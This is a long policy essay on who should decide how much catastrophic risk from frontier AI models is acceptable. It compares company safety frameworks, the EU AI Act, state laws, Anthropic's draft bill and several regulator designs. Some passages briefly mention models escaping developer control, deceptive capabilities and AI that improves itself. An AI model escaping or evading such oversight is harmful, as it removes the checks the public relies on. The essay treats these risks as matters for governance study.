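As of December 2026, American companies decide for themselves whether to release a frontier AI model. No federal law requires a licence, and neither Congress nor any state has set a maximum permitted chance of catastrophe from AI models. Officials can stop a release only if they find some other legal power to do so, as they did with a model called Fable 5 in June. European regulators can intervene more easily, but they also start from the company's own view of how much risk is acceptable.

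### What companies promise

Most leading developers have published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company typically names the capabilities it considers dangerous, says when it will test for them, and promises not to deploy a model with any of them until the right safeguards are ready. The company chooses the capabilities, judges the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

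Companies sometimes choose to delay frontier models. Anthropic postponed training its next one from November 2026 to January 2027. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But Anthropic can reverse both decisions at any time, and its competitors don't have to follow. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

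### What European regulators can do

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the big American developers have signed a code of practice that explains how. Under the code, each provider defines levels of risk for each danger, such as a cyberattack or loss of control over the model, and says which levels it considers acceptable. It promises not to put a model on the market if the risk, plus a margin for uncertainty, is above the level it has set. It sends its risk framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

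Since August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers. It can test a model itself, demand more safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can release a model without waiting for approval unless the Commission intervenes. The AI Office can object that a company accepts too much risk, but neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit. If one provider accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing an epidemic and another accepted 1 in 100,000, officials would have to decide for themselves whether the first was reckless.

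### What American states require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise. It also gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for stricter laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

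The California law defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must say how they assess such risks and publish a report on each new model. The state can fine a company that breaks its published promises, but the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk or let an official block a release.

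States can also try the courts. Eight states suing OpenAI want a judge to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

### How officials stopped Fable 5

After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department stopped it with export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The controls barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

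OpenAI also came under pressure and made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies thought the demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. So the same officials decided how much risk was acceptable, judged the evidence and controlled the release. There was no stated limit that outsiders could check their decisions against. Fable 5 may have become safer in those 18 days, or officials may have decided to accept more risk.

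Mowshowitz thinks a dangerous model has to be withdrawn before the argument about it starts, and the government showed that it could force a withdrawal. But he says the government's improvised method damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal power that the company could quickly challenge in court.

### An industry-funded regulator

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standing body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) summarise the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once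 the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States.

Three days later, news broke that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal, the plan came about because Wall Street firms wanted less risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks and technology companies wanted the government to treat them consistently. The plan was still under review at the White House, and it wasn't clear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

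Thomas offers the most detailed design. Congress would make membership compulsory for any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including internal deployment. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to a supervising agency and finally to a federal court. Providers of computing power would pay for the system through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers.

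One of his reasons is practical. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. He concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire and the same industry funding, but says it never has.

His other reason is the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss the heads of most agencies. The president couldn't dismiss the board of a private body. In Thomas's design, board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. But the supervising agency, which the president would control, would have to approve the budget and every rule. It could veto new board members, and write a rule itself if the body failed to respond properly to a request for one. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons, which courts could review. This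 would make interference slower and easier to see, but wouldn't prevent it.

Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. But a new independent member would need majority approval from each group. With ten industry members, any five could block a candidate they thought too strict. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but this rule would also give the industry a say in who oversees it.

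Nguyen and colleagues think such a body could work but don't trust its funding. They compare the body with credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards that define "safe". Companies would also have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

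David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has the opposite worry. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expects long delays, regulatory capture by the biggest companies and a Chinese victory in the AI race.

The proposed 30 days is much shorter than the years he says drugs and aircraft take. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a month's delay would use up a twelfth to a sixth of the lead. The loss wouldn't grow with every release if developers could work on the next model while testers examined the last one. But a strict time limit, like the NRC's new deadlines, could end a review too soon.

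Who sets the limit matters more for democratic control than the funding or the queue. Thomas leaves the level of acceptable risk to rules that the board approves and the supervising agency accepts. The board would therefore have a good deal of goal independence, though voters choose none of its members.

### Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies disagree about whether anyone outside the company should be able to block a model's release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator OpenAI proposed in June would have no power to block a release, while Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should have this power over models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", but warned against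 heavy-handed regulation.

By October, Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft bill and shown it to a few congressional offices. *Politico* published it on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes what would have to happen before the government could stop a model:

- The model must pose a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
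- The harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the judge must agree.

Independent evaluators would assess developers and their models regularly, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

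The figures of 50 people and $1 billion fix how large a harm must be. They don't say how likely it must be, which depends on what a judge thinks "imminent" means. Suppose one judge requires the harm to be more likely than not within a year, and another requires only a chance above 1 in 10,000. They consider three models, one of which is the hypothetical release with a 0.1% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. (All these figures are invented.)

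| Model | Chance of harm within a year | People killed or seriously injured | Expected casualties | Judge who wants more than 50% | Judge who wants more than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers shut down a hospital | 60% | 60 | 36 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Helps attackers shut down a smaller hospital | 90% | 40 | 36 | Allows | Allows |
| Might help someone start an epidemic | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Allows | Blocks |

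Neither judge can block the second model, because 40 casualties are too few. The first judge also leaves the third model on sale, even though its expected casualties are nearly 28 times those of the model this judge blocks. "Imminent" may also exclude a slow danger, such as a biological attack that takes three years to prepare, until it is almost too late to prevent.

The draft would give the decision to federal judges, who are more secure than any regulator because they serve for life and the president can't dismiss them. But a judge has no target to meet and no staff of engineers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. So the judge would settle the science as well as the acceptable risk.

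The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though the judge could block the model only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties.

Other critics say the evaluators would be weak. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or say what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also override state laws such as California's, so only Congress could tighten the rules afterwards. Relying on Congress is in tension with Anthropic's own warnings about how slowly political institutions move. In June,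 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to a talking tree that takes a day to say hello.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. His company had reason to worry, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export controls. Cimino said the size threshold came from California law. That law uses it to help determine what a company must assess and disclose, whereas the draft uses it to limit when the government can act.

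He also said the draft wouldn't replace the government's export controls or national security powers, although news outlets report that it forbids every other department from suspending a model. If he is right, officials could still treat another model as they treated Fable 5. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised changes, particularly to the part about state laws.

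A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on outside evaluators but would license them and set their standards. It would also let the government halt dangerous deployments. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Amodei's outline

Six weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published a more ambitious plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and the state of safeguards.

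According to InfoCom, government agencies or licensed testers would run the tests. The government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. States could set stricter rules than federal law, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

The speed limit is meant to stop AI models from building ever better successors without human involvement. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

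If the newest model did most of the work of building its successor and took six months, a 90-day wait would cut the number of new generations in three years from six to four. If AI improved so much that the work took only one month, the wait would hold the company to one generation every four months instead of one every month. That would slow the company a lot, but each generation would still arrive sooner than when the work took six months. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that the waits are too short and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

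Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He accepts that the risk can't be zero and says the right choices can make it "very small", but he gives no number. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

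Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, say scientists can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies continue to act dangerously with the government's endorsement. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the government more than the companies. He complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

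### Standards, charters and a ban

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants clear standards, continuous testing and reports of serious failures. Under her October framework, as MeriTalk describes it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical body within the Commerce Department, would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would check before release that a developer met them. NIST has the technical skill to design tests, but its staff would have to choose how much risk to allow if Congress didn't. Because NIST is not a regulator, another body might also have to enforce the standards.

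Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes chartering AI companies rather than approving individual models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more and renew it every ten years. A new federal authority would approve smaller companies. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, supports the plan, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before doing business.

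Jayapal's framework would have Congress vote on whether a company may operate, not on each model it releases. A model released in the ninth year of a company's charter could be far more dangerous than anything Congress had in mind when it voted, so high-risk systems would also need federal approval after tests in isolated government facilities. The officials who gave that approval, rather than Congress, would make the risk trade-off. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter.

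Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to make the trade-off itself. In September they introduced a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Casar argues that superintelligent AI would be too powerful for humans to control, which would mean that no test before release would be enough.

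Amodei objects that a ban or pause would be infeasible and would give up the benefits. It would also bind American companies more reliably than Chinese ones. Even under a ban, officials would have to decide whether it covers a particular model, and Westover and Sheffield's doubts about testing apply here too. But the officials' job would be narrower, because they wouldn't have to weigh a superintelligent model's benefits against its dangers.

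| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who measures the risk | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | The company, sometimes with outside testers | The company |
| EU AI Act and code | The company, subject to review by the AI Office | The company, though the Commission can run its own tests | The Commission |
| California's law | The company | The company, with public bodies checking its claims | The company |
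| Fable 5 restrictions | Federal officials | Federal officials | The Commerce Department |
| Thomas's industry body | Its board, with the supervising agency's approval | Its staff | The body, subject to appeal |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress sets the size of harm, and a judge decides how likely it must be | Evaluators whom developers can pay, but the judge decides whom to believe | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
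| Amodei's outline | Limits that the law has yet to define | Government agencies or licensed testers | The government |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, unless Congress gives it a limit | Government and independent experts | Depends on who enforces the standards |
| Jayapal's charters | Congress for large companies, federal officials for high-risk models | Government testers | Federal officials |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Congress | Officials who apply the definition | Congress, by statute |

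### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders support a bill but may meet resistance from the White House. President Trump, who could veto a bill, has called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" (Truthout, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*).

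The ban and the charters therefore have little chance before 2029. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it has a sponsor from each party. So does a Senate bill on catastrophic risk by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Even these bills could fail over whether to override state laws, which technology companies want and Democrats have mostly resisted.

An industry body could start without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers and protect them from antitrust suits. Federal departments could then refuse to buy AI from companies that didn't follow the body's standards. But a company that didn't need government customers could ignore those standards.

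### How AI regulation does on Tucker's conditions

Tucker would judge any plan for an independent AI regulator by seven conditions. The grades below are for a regulator that could approve or refuse frontier models without a politician's consent.

| Tucker's condition | Grade | Reason | What a defender of independence could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state the goal | Not yet met | Legislators have said how large a harm counts but not how likely it may be | The Dutch parliament set a limit for floods, so Congress could set one for AI |
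| Preferences are stable and the problem is serious | Partly met | Polls consistently favour caution, but they don't show an agreed limit | Britain and the United States set reactor limits without one |
| Politicians would struggle to stick to a policy | Met | The benefits of a release come before most of the harm, and rivalry with China adds pressure to approve | Would agree |
| The tools work and outside experts can judge the results | Not met | Nobody has a settled way to measure the risk, and much of the expertise is inside the companies | A refusal can prevent harm even when the estimate is rough |
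| The agency makes no big choices about values or political power | Not met | It would weigh possible deaths against cures, growth and national power | Congress could make those choices first |
| Committees can oversee the agency | Partly met | Several committee members have drafted plans, but some test results would be secret | Committees already oversee intelligence agencies |
| Esteem keeps officials to the goal | Doubtful | The public rarely notices a disaster that didn't happen, and developers pay far more | A profession of safety evaluators could give its members a reputation to protect |

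The grade on tools could improve fastest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models soon become too capable for standard tests, test results often lack a stated margin of error, and a system may change after it passes. They would certify a company's testing and monitoring rather than a single result, and describe early findings as provisional. But a provisional finding is a weak basis for blocking a product worth billions or for reassuring the public that a model is safe.

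Blocking a model also does less good if people can get a similar one elsewhere. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American systems. Thomas would allow foreign models on American cloud services only if they were registered, though he admits that a determined user could get around this. A regulator that blocked a dangerous American model might therefore stop a domestic company from profiting from it without removing the danger.

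The condition about values and political power would be hard to meet even with perfect tests. A regulator with early access to every frontier model would know about cyber weapons before most of the government did, and Nguyen and colleagues expect foreign spies to target it. It could also decide which of several very valuable companies reached the market first. Congress could limit this power by fixing the maximum risk and requiring the same tests for everyone. That would settle the trade-off between lives and benefits, but it would not settle who controls the secret information the regulator receives.

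Secrecy also weakens oversight. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential reports for the company, and classified details for people with clearance. A congressional committee could see the classified details, but most of the outside experts Tucker relies on could not.

The seventh condition depends partly on pay. An evaluator who hopes to earn $1 million a year at a developer has a reason not to annoy developers. Thomas proposes that the industry body pay salaries at that level and license the safety officers who sign off tests inside companies. An officer who approved a dangerous model could lose the licence, and one with a good record could take that record to another employer. Such a record is closer to the esteem Tucker wants than a reputation based only on whether a disaster has happened.

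These conditions are stricter for some proposals than for others. Tucker would let the Commerce Department work with a vague mandate because it answers to the president. He would be much stricter with Thomas's board, which voters couldn't remove even indirectly, and with the judge in Anthropic's draft. On his view, Congress would have to say how much risk is too much before giving either the power to decide.

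## How can elected politicians keep the trade-off and still use an expert agency?

Legislators can decide how much risk is too much without judging every AI model themselves. They can combine their decision with an agency's expertise in at least six ways. The methods differ in speed, in how easily voters can see who is responsible, and in how well they resist pressure from companies and politicians.

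### Experts propose a number and legislators vote on it

In Britain, ministers and Parliament set limits on greenhouse gas emissions after an expert agency advises them. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the independent Climate Change Committee recommends a carbon budget, which caps the country's total emissions over five years. The minister must take the advice into account but can propose a different figure. The budget becomes law only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and the government must then publish policies for meeting it.

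Ministers have proposed the Climate Change Committee's figure for all seven carbon budgets. The Environmental Audit Committee, a committee of MPs, reports in *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) that governments followed the advice on the first six. The seventh also matches the advice and became law on 24 June 2026, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). The LSE says more cautiously that governments have "largely followed" the advice, because Parliament passed the fourth budget subject to a review in 2014. The review left the figure unchanged.

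Seven out of seven could mean that the advice was good or that Parliament barely examined it. In a letter to the energy secretary, the Environmental Audit Committee (2024) complained that the sixth budget was debated for 17 minutes in a Commons committee and 65 minutes in a Lords committee. Both Houses then approved it without a recorded vote. The government hadn't yet chosen its policies, so MPs agreed to cut emissions by more than three-quarters from their 1990 level without knowing who would pay.

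The Climate Change Committee also does more than report the science. Before recommending a figure, it considers costs, competitiveness and the effect on people who struggle to heat their homes. If politicians always accept its figure, the experts are in effect choosing the trade-off. A panel on AI risk could instead offer legislators several limits and describe the consequences of each. It might estimate, for example, that a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on attacks that kill more than 1,000 people would block one release in 20, while a limit of 1 in a million would block half. (These figures are invented.)

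The seventh carbon budget was more contested. The government agreed to a debate in the full House of Commons, and Holder's *'A decisive moment'* reports that the government won comfortably despite Conservative and Reform UK opposition. Voters can now see which parties support the figure, but companies have more reason to doubt that it will survive a change of government. In July 2026 the official list of *Carbon Budgets* still described the plan for meeting the budget as forthcoming. In their letter, the MPs had suggested publishing a draft plan at least 12 sitting weeks before the vote.

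A numerical limit set in law gives courts something to enforce. The campaign group Friends of the Earth has twice won cases against the UK government over inadequate plans for meeting carbon budgets. Courts would find a limit on AI risk harder to enforce, because officials can add up emissions but can only estimate the chance that AI will contribute to an epidemic.

The seventh budget took 16 months to go from advice to law. That would be far too slow for approving individual AI models, but it is tolerable for a limit meant to last for years.

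### Ministers set the aim in a published letter

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which tries to prevent financial crises, gets its aims from elected politicians. Parliament made financial stability the committee's main objective. At least once a year, the Treasury sends it a public letter, called a remit, which sets out the government's economic policy and recommends what the committee should consider. The committee decides how to pursue its aims, for example by setting how much extra capital banks must build up in good times. It can reject a recommendation, but has to explain why.

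A minister could send an AI regulator a similar letter stating the maximum acceptable risk, whose deaths count and how strong the evidence must be. The agency would turn these into tests. The minister could revise the letter within weeks, and voters would know who had signed it.

However, the Treasury's letters don't say how often Britain should expect a financial crisis. In a November 2024 letter, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told financial regulators to do more for economic growth. In December 2025 the committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital from about 14% to about 13% of banks' risk-weighted assets. It gave technical reasons, and might have lowered the benchmark without the letter. But no elected politician had said how much extra risk of a crisis was worth accepting for growth, so the officials had to judge that themselves.

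A remit makes it harder for a minister to pressure officials in secret, but it doesn't stop a developer from lobbying the minister. A legislature could let the minister tighten the limit without a vote but require one to loosen it.

### An override that voters can see

Canada's finance minister can overrule the central bank, but only in public. After consulting the bank's governor, the minister must specify in a written order what the bank has to do and for how long. The government must publish the order immediately and put it before Parliament within 15 days.

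The power grew out of a dispute around 1960, when ministers criticised the bank's tight monetary policy but denied responsibility for it. The next governor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the bank would run monetary policy but the government could openly overrule it. Parliament wrote this into law in 1967, and no minister has used the power. Ministers can no longer claim they are unable to change a policy they dislike.

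An AI law could let a minister approve a model that the agency had refused, as long as the minister published the agency's risk estimate with the order. An override would take days, and the minister would be clearly responsible for it. The law would also have to forbid private instructions to the agency, because a minister who can quietly threaten officials does not need a public override. An American president who can dismiss the head of the agency can make such threats.

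A politician can overrule an agency openly and still do it for bad reasons. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's plan to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The head of the FDA publicly disagreed, so everyone knew whose decision it was, and in 2013 a federal judge overturned it as politically motivated. That took 16 months, which would be too late if the override had released a dangerous AI model. An order to release one therefore shouldn't take effect until legislators have had time to block it.

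### Easy to halt, hard to approve

A legislature could let an agency halt any model's release on its own, but require a legislative vote before the release of any model above a stated risk. Suppose the legislature sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The agency could approve models below that limit by itself. For a model above it, the agency would have to confirm that the safeguards work, and legislators would have to vote that the remaining risk is worth taking.

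Britain does something similar with new types of reactor. Before anyone can use one, a minister has to decide that its benefits outweigh the harm its radiation could do to health, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the decision. The nuclear regulator must separately license each plant, and can order a plant to shut down without asking Parliament. In 2010 Parliament approved two designs, about two years after the industry applied.

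The powers are unequal because the agency can lift a mistaken halt after society has lost some time, but a mistaken approval may be permanent. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that the company controlled or could shut off. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy.

Suppose the agency and the legislature would each wrongly approve one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are independent and both must approve a model, only one dangerous model in 100 gets through. But if each also wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, together they reject 19 safe models in 100. And if one president controls both the agency and the majority in the legislature, their mistakes won't be independent, so the second approval may add little.

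Delay also leads to deaths. If a model would save 2,000 lives a year, waiting three months for a vote means 500 more people die. With every life counted equally, the wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by at least 0.05 percentage points. That is a good reason to set the threshold for a vote high enough that most models never need one.

Developers would press the agency for estimates just below the risk limit, so the law should apply the limit to the top of the range of credible estimates. Legislators may also try to hide their approval of risks above the limit. In 1979 a cabinet-level committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam in Tennessee from the Endangered Species Act, although the dam was nearly finished. Congress then exempted it through a clause in a spending bill, and the House adopted the clause in under a minute. The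 law should therefore require a separate, recorded vote to approve any risk above the limit.

### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that the government set the required outcomes and private firms work out how to achieve them. The government would license several private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. Developers could choose the cheapest or most efficient and switch whenever they liked. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke a licence. Unlike the single industry body Thomas proposes, these regulators would compete.

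To reduce the danger of biological weapons, for example, the government would set a date by which developers had to hire a licensed firm to attack their models and look for weaknesses. A public expert group would license only firms whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model wouldn't help terrorists make listed toxins. The group would keep checking the firms' methods as attacks improved.

Hadfield and Clark think that governments can't invent safety technology as fast as companies invent AI, and that companies' own safety teams answer to executives instead of voters. A market of licensed regulators would give investors a reason to pay for better tests. The government would also have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Countries wouldn't have to agree on one set of rules, since each could license the regulators that met its own standards.

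The danger is that regulators will compete for customers by asking less of them. Suppose a regulator can earn an extra $50 million a year by being lenient, and would lose a licence worth $200 million if the government caught it. Leniency pays unless the yearly chance of getting caught is above 25%. For self-driving cars, auditors could catch a lenient regulator by comparing crash rates. But a regulator that allows a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic will probably have a spotless record for decades. To catch it, auditors would have to attack the models themselves, which takes much of the expertise the government was trying to buy.

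The European Union uses this approach for medical devices. Governments authorise private certifiers, and manufacturers choose one and pay it. The system has brought many thousands of devices to market without a large public agency. But one certifier kept approving a French company's quality controls for years while the company filled breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

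Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the FAA's oversight of Boeing as warnings of this danger, and say the government must be willing to revoke licences. They also concede that two or three developers are too few to support a competitive market, and few companies build frontier models.

The plan keeps the trade-off with politicians only if they define the required outcome precisely. In the biological weapons example, the expert group decides what "high confidence" means, so it would also decide how much risk to accept unless the legislature defined the term with a number.

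Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. Developers that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their users. The body would certify whole companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. The liability shield could attract cautious companies, but a reckless one could stay out. The shield would also leave some victims with nobody to sue except the attacker.

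### Supervisors with wide discretion

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, has published several arguments for giving officials more flexibility. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a British regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes something like bank supervision. The law would require companies to accept supervision before training a model above a certain amount of computing power. Supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff. At first they might only spread good practice between companies, but if they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence.

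This is the fastest design, and the only one of the six built around watching what companies do with their models before release. It also suits an industry with few leading companies, because the agency could give each one a dedicated team. The Federal Reserve has long done this with the largest banks.

One objection to supervision is that it returns the trade-off to officials. Wills says supervisors would bring the public interest into decisions that companies now make alone. But supervisors who care about the public can still disagree about how much risk to accept, and voters would rarely learn why a release had gone ahead. Wills admits that supervisors may act arbitrarily or defer too much to companies that pay far better salaries, but he doesn't think these problems outweigh the benefits. Supervisors may also be slow to act on what they find, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank.

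Legislators could accept Wills's case for access to information without giving supervisors full discretion. Supervisors who found something unexpected could demand temporary precautions stricter than the statutory limit requires, but they could never approve a risk above that limit.

| Design | Speed | Whom voters can hold responsible | Main weakness under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the experts' number | More than a year, but votes are rare | Legislators | A new majority can change the number |
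| Published remit | Weeks | The minister | Developers can lobby the minister to loosen it |
| Public override | Days | The minister | Private threats can replace public orders |
| Unequal powers | Hours to halt, months for a risky approval | The agency for halts, legislators for risky approvals | Estimates may end up just below the line |
| Regulatory markets | Depends on the private regulator | Unclear, since three parties share the work | Developers can switch to a more lenient regulator |
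| Supervision | Hours or days | Officials, but mostly in secret | Supervisors depend on companies for information and perhaps future jobs |

### Expiry dates and citizens' assemblies

A limit could expire after, say, three years, so that legislators had to vote on it again once they knew more about AI. The law must say what happens if they don't vote. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme that protected dangerous chemical plants from terrorists, and federal officials lost the power to enforce its rules even though Congress had not voted to end that protection. An AI law could avoid this by keeping the old limit in force until legislators replaced it, and holding the agency to a stricter limit for anything it approved in the meantime.

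Before each vote on the risk limit, a citizens' assembly could advise politicians. In Ireland, where politicians had avoided the subject of abortion for decades, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence and recommended much more liberal laws in 2017. A parliamentary committee studied their advice, and two-thirds of voters then approved the change in a referendum. An assembly on AI could compare several risk limits and the benefits that each would delay or prevent. It would have a harder task than South Korea's panel on two reactors, which didn't have to name an acceptable chance of disaster. The assembly should see each risk described in more than one way, since wording can change people's choices.

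A citizens' assembly takes months, and voters can't remove its members, so it should advise legislators and leave the decision to them. Its advice could still make legislators more willing to vote on the trade-off, since they could point out that ordinary people had studied the question and reached the same answer.

### Would legislators choose a number in time?

Most legislators would rather not set an acceptable level of risk. Congress still hasn't defined "adequate protection" from nuclear reactors. A politician who votes to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death can expect an opponent to use that vote in an advertisement. Carbon budgets are easier to vote for because they are set in tonnes of gas rather than deaths.

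Congress could put pressure on itself to vote by passing an AI law with a strict interim limit, proposed by experts, that applies until legislators choose their own. Developers who thought the limit too strict would lobby for a vote, whereas a lax limit would lead them to lobby for delay. Legislators might still leave the experts' number in place for years, as they did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals. But they would have voted for the strict default, and anyone who disliked it would know to ask Congress to change it.

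Another objection, that AI changes too fast for any legislature, is stronger against voting on tests than against voting on limits. A new model can make a test for dangerous biological knowledge useless within weeks, but it doesn't change how many deaths people think a cure is worth.

Legislators would still have to act quickly when a model needed their approval. Congress has promised yes-or-no votes on trade agreements, without amendments, within 90 days in session. Those days can stretch over many months, so an AI law would need a shorter deadline, such as 30 calendar days. That would fit within the wait Amodei proposes between generations of models. The vote could become a formality, as it did for the sixth carbon budget, unless the agency published its estimate at the start and legislators heard from experts who disagreed with it.

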